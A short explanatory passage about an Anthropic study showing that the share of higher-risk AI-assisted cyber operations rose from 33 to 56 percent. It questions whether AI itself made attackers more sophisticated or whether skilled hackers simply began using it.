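AI companies have a different sample because they can detect attackers who leave nothing behind on a server. In a study of people who misused AI for cyber operations, Anthropic found that the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study period to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic suggests that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations more easily. But its ratings are based on what people did with AI, not on what they could have done without it.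 The share could also have risen because skilled hackers started using AI for work they used to do by hand.
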